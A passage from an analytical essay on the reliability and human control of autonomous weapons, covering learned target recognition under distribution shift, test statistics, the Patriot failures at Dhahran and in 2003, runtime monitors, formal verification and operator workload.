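An engineer who writes a target profile by hand might require an object five to seven metres long, with tracks and a hot engine. Other people can read that rule and argue with it. Software can instead learn a rule from images. People collect pictures, label each one "carrier" or "other", and run a training program that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the software's answers match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can read it.

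Many different rules can fit the same pictures. If every carrier in the training set stood on grass and every truck stood on tarmac, "on grass" would identify the carriers as well as "has tracks". The software could then learn to identify carriers by the grass, even though the labels recorded exactly what people intended.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested for this in radar images. A modern network identified the correct vehicle type 99.1% of the time on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicle types that researchers have used for more than 25 years. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network. It still identified the correct type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that much of the information needed to identify the vehicles is in the ground around them,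 though it doesn't prove that the first network ignored the vehicles.

In a second experiment, Shaya used a newer set of pictures of 40 civilian vehicle types, training the network on simple scenes and testing it on cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8% on new pictures from the training scenes and 22.8% on pictures from the cluttered scenes. When the training and test pictures showed only the vehicles, accuracy on those from the cluttered scenes rose to 30.8%. The background had therefore caused some of the errors, but most of the drop remained without it.

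Accuracy also fell sharply when the viewing angle changed. Networks that recognised 83% to 89% of vehicles at the angle they had trained on recognised about 57% when the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees, and 26% when it differed by 45 degrees. Shaya then gave the network pictures of most vehicle types from the test angle but left out a few types. At a 45-degree difference, it recognised the missing types only 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no pictures of any type from that angle. It assigned most images of the missing types to types it had been shown from that angle. A drone might likewise classify an armoured ambulance as a carrier if its makers had photographed hundreds of carriers from above but no armoured ambulances.

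Telling 40 civilian vehicle models apart is harder than telling a tank from a van, and mistaking one van for another would do no harm. The low scores therefore don't directly measure how often a weapon would attack the wrong target. The size of the drop in scores is more informative, because a test in familiar scenes would not have revealed it.

Researchers call such a change in conditions distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds, and three of them fit the officer's problem closely. Here *x* is what the sensor receives and *y* is the correct label:

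- In a covariate shift, the inputs change. A model trained on daytime pictures has to work at night.
- In a label shift, the mix of labels *p(y)* changes, while things with a given label look the same as before. This is what happens in the vehicle calculation when the civilian traffic disappears.
- In a concept shift, the inputs *p(x)* stay the same but the correct label for a given input, *p(y|x)*, changes. The bus that no longer carries soldiers is an example.

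Weather is a covariate shift that any drone will encounter. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, used a simulator to create aerial pictures of a city in rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. When a model trained on clear-weather pictures was tested in clear weather, 75% of the objects it marked were correct, and it found 62% of the objects present. In the hardest mixture of bad weather, these figures fell to 16% and 14%. Models trained on one kind of bad weather did better in the same mixture, with 40% to 46% of the objects they marked correct, but they still found only about a quarter of the objects present.

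The team also tried rules that discard suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle. These rules raised the share of the clear-weather model's detections that were correct from 16% to 54%, and the model still found 13% of the objects. The rules removed many false detections and few real ones, which is encouraging for people who want to write better limits, but almost half of the remaining detections were wrong.

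Software that had never trained on real military footage has also performed poorly on it. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new videos from military sites in France and Norway. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The best reached about 30%. For small objects seen from the air, none exceeded 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

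Some of those errors would hardly matter in a war. The stricter measure requires a detector to draw a box closely around the vehicle, and some detectors lost marks for leaving out a tank's gun barrel. But the test was easier than the officer's task in one important way. The researchers merged civilian and military vehicles into one class, so a detector could score full marks without distinguishing a tank from a delivery van.

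An army would presumably train its software on military pictures, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. Training on pictures that merely resemble the new conditions can also narrow the gap. When the team gave the detectors extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities, one detector's score on aerial views rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, though its score on views from the ground fell from 26.9% to 18.9%. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used AI-generated pictures to prepare detectors for new regions and improved on ordinary training by 4% to 23%. Both methods require people to know beforehand roughly where the weapon will be used, which armies often but not always do.

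Another option is to abort in unfamiliar conditions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) discusses software that monitors a deployed model for signs that its inputs have changed. The officer's drone could land if the scene looked too unlike its training pictures. This limit would be sensible and might well catch fog or snow, but it can't catch a pure concept shift, where the picture is familiar and only its legal meaning has changed.

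### Narrow tasks and empty places

Defenders of design limits can accept all of this and reply that sensible armies don't send such weapons into traffic. The record largely supports them. According to the Red Cross position paper, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons, landmines aside, only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. The paper also says that a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time, so the record doesn't show how well design limits work on their own.

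The reply makes good sense for a weapon that shoots down rockets aimed at a base. Very few civilian objects are small, fast and on course to hit the base, so "an object on this path at this speed" comes close to describing what the defenders mean to hit. A rocket also doesn't surrender or change its use in flight. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in ground combat, accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. The ICRC's 2019 report likewise says that restricting a weapon's task, surroundings, operating time and area makes the consequences more predictable, though it doubts that autonomous weapons could be used lawfully outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

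Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives an example in which limits written in advance almost fully express what a person intended. She argues that an arrow with automatic stabilisers that return it to the path its archer programmed is not under human control in flight, but is acting in line with human intent. She compares it to a Tomahawk missile flying to a target that people have selected. In these cases the intention is about a place, which is easy to write down as coordinates, but the method works much less well when the target is "enemy carriers, wherever they are".

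Devitt also suggests a more ambitious reply, that systems with better and faster knowledge than people might be justified because they could do less harm. If a child walked into the targeted building after launch, for example, such a weapon could notice and turn away. That may be right, but it relies on the weapon to judge new circumstances, whereas in the argument from narrow tasks, the limits are meant to leave it nothing new to judge.

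The argument from narrow tasks seems to hold under four conditions:

- The target is military by nature.
- Few or no protected things in the area match the profile, and no civilians are close enough for the attack to harm them.
- Both of those facts stay true until the weapon strikes or stops searching.
- The weapon meets conditions similar to those in its training and tests.

The Red Cross paper derives a similar standard from the law. Since a user doesn't know which strike will happen, she has to judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. She also has to allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. She can do this only if her limits leave few enough possibilities to consider. A defensive gun at sea might meet this standard. The officer's drone meets the first condition, and might meet the fourth if its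 makers tested it over similar farmland in similar weather. Whether it meets the second and third depends on what uses the road.

The drone's settings don't record her belief that the farmland is empty. If a country fair is being held there, with a thousand parked cars, the drone will search them all. She could include part of that belief by setting the drone to land if it counts more than five vehicles of any kind in the square. The count would rely on the same camera, but even if the camera can't distinguish an ambulance from a carrier, it can probably still detect that the field is full of vehicles.

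## Whether the software keeps to its limits

A rule that tells the drone to land when it counts more than five vehicles helps only if the drone then lands. If the officer draws her square around a country fair and the drone searches the parked cars, the drone has kept to a badly chosen limit, and better intelligence might have prevented the mistake. If she draws it around an empty field and the drone hits a barn two kilometres away, the limit was sound but the drone did not keep to it. Preventing that failure depends on the drone's code, sensors and moving parts.

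McFarland claims that software control is human control, except when the weapon malfunctions. The claim's scope therefore depends on how often weapons malfunction and whether anyone can find that out before using them.

### The rounded clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery was there to stop such missiles but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traces the failure to a rounding error.

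When a Patriot's radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next. The radar then processes only the signals from the range gate, a window around that spot. If the object turns up in the window, the system treats it as a Scud and can fire. The prediction depends on the Scud's speed and the time of the last radar detection.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second from when it was last switched on. To make its prediction, it had to convert that count into seconds, using registers that held only 24 bits. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimal, so the computer dropped the digits that did not fit. GAO's figures imply that each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to about a third of a second. GAO's figures imply that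 a Scud travels about two kilometres a second, so the window was then 687 metres off.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the window has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

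Engineers had designed the Patriot to move around Europe, run for a few hours in one place and shoot at aircraft. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at more than twice the speed of those aircraft. Nobody had turned the assumption that it would run for only a few hours into a limit. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so a forced restart every eight hours would have kept the error small. The officer's drone already has a limit of this kind, and in a 20-minute flight the same rounding error would come to about a thousandth of a second.

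The Army had known about the problem since 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. The Israelis had attached recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other users didn't run their Patriots for that long, and they never worked out when the error would make the system useless. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape carrying the software had been in Saudi Arabia since 24 February.

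The Patriot failure at Dhahran shows that software can run exactly as written and still not do what people intended, because of an error too small to notice in a short test. The Patriot failed by not firing, however, so Dhahran is not an example of a weapon attacking the wrong target.

### The gun at Lohatla

A mechanical fault can also make a weapon exceed its limits. On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at Lohatla, a South African army training centre. According to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), the gun was one of eight in a line, spaced 20 metres apart, on the exercise's first day of live fire. Technicians had just repaired it. The mount swung 90 degrees to the left, which would have pointed the barrels along the line, and the gun fired a short burst.

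*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that a military board of inquiry and the police both concluded that software had not killed the soldiers. The board found that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. It also found sheared pins on ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, according to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008). A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

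Lohatla is therefore poor evidence that software breaks its limits, and better evidence that a limit needs something physical to enforce it. Richard Young, a defence technology executive whom Engelbrecht interviewed, thought that the gun's end-stops had not been in place. These barriers keep a gun from turning outside a set arc, and Young said they would also have cut off the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems. He disagreed with the official finding that nobody had been negligent.

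### What testing can show

Suppose the drone's makers fly it 300 times and it never leaves its square. Let *p* be the chance that it leaves the square on any one flight. If the flights are independent, the chance of 300 clean flights is (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* is 1%, this is 0.99^300, or just under 5%. A drone that bad would probably have left the square at least once, so the makers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

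For any number of clean trials *n*, the upper bound is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, this gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show with 95% confidence that the drone leaves its square on fewer than one flight in 10,000, the makers would need about 30,000 flights without a failure. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 flights without a failure, or about 470 if the drone failed once. Real missile trials are much smaller. Brimstone's 21 hits in 22 trials are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a miss rate of nearly 20%.

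The bound could be too pessimistic, since a drone that has flown 300 times without failing may never fail. But an army that launches it thousands of times needs to know whether it fails once in 100 flights or once in 10,000, and 300 flights are too few to establish that.

The calculation also assumes that the test flights resemble the real ones. A thousand one-hour tests of the Patriot would not have revealed its clock fault, because after an hour the window was only seven metres off. Simulators make 30,000 flights practical, but they would miss the same fault if the clock restarted for every flight. Strictly, the count of test flights also starts again whenever someone changes the software, and the Army changed the Patriot's six times during the conflict.

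The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The drone's clean flights are evidence of its reliability. The officer also needs to know what it will do this afternoon, over this road, in this weather, and she may not learn much about that from an average over 300 other afternoons.

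An enemy can deliberately trigger a failure that testing missed. If the drone leaves its square only when it receives an unusual sequence of satellite signals, the testers might never see the failure, but an enemy who discovers that sequence can transmit it every day. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* says that "testers can only harden a system against known risks".

### When every copy has the same fault

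Copies of a program share the same faults, so they can all fail at once, whereas soldiers make different mistakes. If an army launches 1,000 drones a day, each with a 1% chance of breaking its limits, and the failures are independent, about ten drones will break their limits each day and almost never more than 20. If instead the whole 1% comes from one fault, triggered by a kind of weather that occurs on one day in 100, no drones will break their limits on 99 days and all 1,000 will on the other. The average is still ten a day, but an army that had prepared for ten failures would be badly unprepared for 1,000.

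In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, reports that eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew where the line was, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Eight separate faults are very unlikely to have appeared at the same moment, so the aircraft probably shared one.

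Shared faults also weaken the evidence from tests. If the makers fly 300 identical drones through one storm, the test is closer to one trial than to 300, because every drone runs the same software in the same storm.

Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make exactly the same mistake. That seems right about split-second errors, but it is less true of errors that come from shared orders or training, such as when a headquarters sends every unit a wrong map. Even then, some soldiers may notice that the map doesn't match what they see.

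### How much damage a failure can do

Scharre is more concerned with what he calls an autonomous weapon's damage potential, the harm it can do before somebody stops it, than with how often it fails. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the surroundings, how fast and how far the weapon can attack, how much ammunition it carries and how long people take to correct it.

He compares weapons that hunt enemy radars, and supposes that all of them have the same faulty sensor, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for targets:

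- An operator fires the HARM missile at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little chance to find anything else.
- The Harpy, a drone that carries a single warhead, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to find a wrong target, but can hit only one.
- A hypothetical drone with several missiles and no human approval could go on hitting wrong targets until it ran out.

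Scharre argues that if a person had to approve each shot from that last drone, she could stop after the first mistake. He concludes that an autonomous weapon could do more damage than an equivalent one that waits for approval, even if the autonomous one fails less often.

His other argument, taken from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", is that failures are bound to happen. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways that nobody predicted. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly causes the next, people have no time to work out what is happening. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, moisture from a leaking seal shut down the cooling pumps, someone had left a backup valve closed, a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed, and another valve stuck open. These faults combined within 13 seconds,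 but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open valve.

More code also means more errors. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some rigorously tested software. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lowest rate it would contain about 2,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody can say in advance which ones.

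The claim that accidents are inevitable "over a long enough time horizon" proves very little by itself, because it is also true of ordinary machines such as bicycles. Scharre notes that nuclear power and space travel have become safer, and that accidents in commercial aviation are rare. His argument is stronger on the rate of accidents, which designers often can't estimate because they leave out the combinations they didn't think of. An army then has good reason to limit the damage an accident can do.

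Scharre therefore gives some support to tight design limits. The officer's drone is limited to one warhead and 20 minutes, so its damage potential is low, and Scharre accepts that people may be able to manage the risks of very simple autonomous weapons in controlled settings. But he adds that armies should count the combined damage potential of all the weapons of one type that are in use at once. Five hundred of the officer's drones would carry 500 warheads and share the same faults.

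### A small program that can overrule a large one

The best technical answer is to stop relying on the complicated software to keep within the limits. It can still fly the drone, search the ground and recognise vehicles, while a much smaller program checks what it does and can overrule it. Engineers call this the Simplex design. On the drone it might work like this:

1. The complex software proposes a move, such as a turn to the north.
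2. The monitor reads the position, the clock and the number of attacks so far. It calculates whether it could still keep the drone within its limits after that move.
3. If it could, the move goes ahead.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor disconnects the complex software. A simple backup program turns the drone round, disarms the warhead and lands.

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the edge of the square. Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres a second and can bank at 45 degrees. Its turning radius is *v*²/*g*, or about 92 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone may travel another 3 metres between checks, and the position reading may be off by 10 metres. The monitor should therefore take over about 105 metres from the edge, and earlier in a strong wind.

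The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the complex software to trust the boundary. The makers could replace the image recognition every month, or let an AI write it, without changing the monitor. The monitor may be a few hundred lines long, which a careful person can read. The metal end-stops that Young described do the same job.

The monitor needs its own power, its own sensors and a direct connection to the warhead. Otherwise, one event could disable both the monitor and the software it checks. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the backups shared a weakness. The plant was ready for an earthquake and for a power cut, but the 2011 earthquake also caused a tsunami, which flooded 12 of its 13 backup generators.

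A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. For a drone over farmland, disarming and landing is safe enough. But when a Scud is approaching, a Patriot battery that holds fire or takes a minute to restart may leave the people it protects to be killed.

A simple monitor can enforce only simple limits, such as those on area, time or number of attacks. To check whether a vehicle is an ambulance, it would need its own image recognition, and then it would no longer be small or easy to understand.

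### What a proof covers

A small monitor is also a good candidate for formal verification, in which people state precisely what a program must or must not do and construct a mathematical proof that it complies for every permitted input. A separate program then checks the proof. The proof covers every sequence of events that its assumptions allow, whereas 300 test flights cover only 300 sequences.

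Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude has now proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

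Claude started from existing tests that feed a software library large amounts of varied data to see whether it crashes. It turned these into mathematical statements that no permitted input causes a crash, and proved them for 239 entry points, the places where the test programs pass in data. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a report in Russian. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove that the repaired version met the same statement. Years of ordinary testing had missed some of these bugs. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory.

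In another project, Google DeepMind and its Gemini 4 Carbon agents proved that the compiled code for the Signal messaging app's encryption matches its specification (Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). None of this software controls a weapon. But a program that compares a position with four corners is far simpler than Signal's encryption, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave such a program unproved.

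However, the guarantees are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Software outside the proof can still fail. A programmer who blogs at kirancodes.me tested a proven version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software the program runs on. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

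For the officer's drone, engineers could prove this:

*If the warhead is armed, the reported position is inside the square.*

What she wants is slightly different:

*If the warhead is armed, the drone is inside the square.*

To get from one to the other, the engineers have to assume something about the world, for example that the reported position is never more than 10 metres out. They could then shrink the permitted area by 10 metres on every side and prove the statement she wants. But they can't prove the assumption from the code. If an enemy sends false satellite signals that shift the reported position by two kilometres, the drone can hit the barn even though the proof is still valid. A second navigation system could expose a sudden jump in position, but a slow drift would be harder to catch, and again only measurement can show whether the second system is accurate.

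The same gap exists in classification, where it is harder to close. Engineers can prove that the drone never dives unless the match score is at least 0.9, but they can't prove that everything scoring that high is a personnel carrier, because nobody has a mathematical definition that picks out carriers from the numbers a camera produces. They can sometimes prove that small changes to a picture won't change the classification, but the original classification may still be wrong.

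Even at Dhahran, where the fault was purely arithmetic, finding it by proof would have depended on what people chose to prove. Trying to prove that the window stays accurate for 100 hours would have exposed the error. But a Patriot could still track a Scud after eight hours, so a proof of that would have succeeded. The designers expected the system to run for only a few hours at a time, so eight might have seemed more than enough.

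### Fewer people to check the tests

Proofs rest on assumptions about sensors and surroundings, so somebody has to test them in realistic conditions. In the United States, the armed services run these trials, and the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

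A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff told the auditors that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also worried that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. The office lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* had reported that the Institute for Defense Analyses received notice ending all its tasks for the office.

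According to GAO, the office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. By then the group that assesses cyber security had nine of its ten positions back, but the land warfare group had only five of its previous 19. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO found that several factors contributed to this.

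Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety, and the services still run their own tests. GAO didn't look at autonomous weapons separately, so its findings can't show that any such weapon has had too little testing. But an independent second opinion matters more when users can't discover a weapon's faults for themselves. If testers know that the drone's position reading drifts near power lines but nobody records it, the officer has no reason to keep her square away from them.

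## Whether a person can watch and intervene in time

Someone watching the drone might catch a fault that the testers missed or never wrote down. Suppose the officer's drone now has a radio, a live video feed and an abort button. That puts her on the loop, but she can protect an ambulance only if she has time to abort the attack.

### From the camera to the abort button

Five things have to happen before she can stop a wrong attack:

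| Step | With the drone | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon reports | The drone transmits its picture and marks the vehicle it has matched | The picture leaves out what she needs to see |
| The person notices | She is looking at the screen at that moment | After an hour of empty fields, her attention has drifted |
| She understands | She realises that the vehicle is an ambulance | The label on the screen reads "carrier" and she believes it |
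| She decides | She chooses to abort | She has too little time, or fears losing a real target |
| The stop order arrives | The signal reaches the drone before it hits | Someone is jamming the link, or the dive is almost over |

If each of the five steps works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, all five work only 59% of the time (0.9^5). To stop 95% of wrong attacks, each step would have to work about 99% of the time. Real failures are often linked, since a shortage of time can make several steps fail at once.

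The reporting step is easy to overlook. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which targeting software filters out the alternatives and shows a commander a single best target, so the commander can't weigh the other possibilities. Similarly, if the drone transmits only a close-up of the vehicle it has matched, the people carrying stretchers may be outside the frame.

People can misread even correct data. In July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had accurate data showing the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The display did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. An engineer with combat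 experience had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. On one reconstruction, the computer had also reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing, so the crew may have been reading the wrong aircraft's altitude. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

### Twenty seconds

Many air defence crews have much less time than that. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 18 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 900 metres a second. It will hit in 18,000 / 900 = 20 seconds.

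A missile flying at 900 metres a second reaches a ship 18 kilometres away in 20 seconds, but the operator has less time than that to intervene. If the ship has to destroy the missile at least 4.5 kilometres away, the interceptor must reach it within 15 seconds. An interceptor flying at the same speed takes five seconds to cover that distance, so it must leave the ship by the tenth second. If the radar needs the first four seconds to confirm the track, the operator has six seconds to notice, understand and decide.

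If six missiles arrive together, the operator has one second for each. If she makes a single decision about the whole salvo, she is approving a category, such as "everything fast on that bearing", and the software determines what belongs in it. If one of the six tracks is a friendly aircraft, she has almost no chance of finding out. Being able to abort an interceptor in flight would give her up to five more seconds in this example, which helps only if she learns something new in that time.

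Ballistic missiles can allow more time. Slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi type and six to seven for another, though a crew has only the time left after its radar detects the missile.

### Twenty drones

A person can also run out of time when nothing is moving fast. Suppose one officer oversees 20 drones and each proposes a target every five minutes, so she receives four proposals a minute. If each review takes 30 seconds, she can review only two a minute, and half the proposals go unreviewed even if she never looks away. If she tries to review them all, she has 15 seconds for each.

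The drones' default determines what happens to the half she doesn't review. If she is in the loop, the drones wait for her and some targets get away, but if she is on the loop, they attack without review. Suppose, in the second case, that 10 of every 100 proposals are wrong and she catches 80% of the wrong ones she reviews. She reviews 50 proposals, five of them wrong, and stops four. The other six wrong attacks go ahead, including five that nobody reviewed.

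Halving the number of drones doesn't quite solve the problem, because proposals won't arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random and each review takes exactly *s* seconds, the average wait before a review begins is

*W* = *ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

where *ρ* is the share of her time that reviews take up. With *s* = 30:

| Drones | Proposals a minute | Share of her time (*ρ*) | Average wait for a review |
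|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 1.6 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 9 | 1.8 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 10 | 2 | 100% | Keeps growing |

A minute's wait may not matter if the target is a parked carrier, but a vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers nearly 700 metres in that time, so even eight drones may be too many for one person to supervise.

Armies have strong reasons to give each person more to review. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) that US units using the Maven Smart System, which helps people find targets, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that relied on more than 2,000 support staff. Maven is not itself an autonomous weapon, but somebody still has to review its recommendations.

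### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although trained people were at its controls. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

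Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

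The crew had very few ways to check the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for one of the identification modes coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder for the other mode had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show.

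The inquiry also criticised the target profile and the training. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered missile types from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the threat known to exist in Iraq. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

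The weapon therefore stayed within a limit that was too wide, and the people in a position to correct it did not do so. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (Bode and Huelss, 2021) says that people were clearly in the loop but lacked the information they needed to doubt the system competently. An officer who saw only the drone's label "carrier" would have the same problem.

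### The F/A-18 over Karbala

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before the Patriot fired. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

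US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command centre, which also misidentified it. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

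The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. In Hawley's account, the director did not understand what his order would do. According to Central Command, the people involved knew what they were ordering but were wrong about the target. In both accounts, people had to act before the launch, and the extra step that commanders had added after the Tornado was shot down didn't save the pilot.

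The second battery's report may have been very weak confirmation. Ding explains that when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles that weren't there. Theodore Postol, a physicist and critic of the Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review that batteries had picked up one another's signals. If so, both reports could have had the same cause, so they were not independent evidence of a missile.

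### What the inquiries said about trust and training

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But the board thought the system's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack and not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. With 60 Patriot units deployed, there were potentially millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

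The board wanted more operator involvement and control, better identification equipment, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors are, or at least could become, a design limit on where the Patriot may fire, so the board evidently saw no conflict between better limits and better supervision.

US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces these failures to problems that began well before the crews' own actions. Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify what it was tracking, but operators' training did not cover this. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment, and thought the system too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. The Army had also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The general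 who commissioned Hawley's review complained of the operators' "absolute trust in automation".

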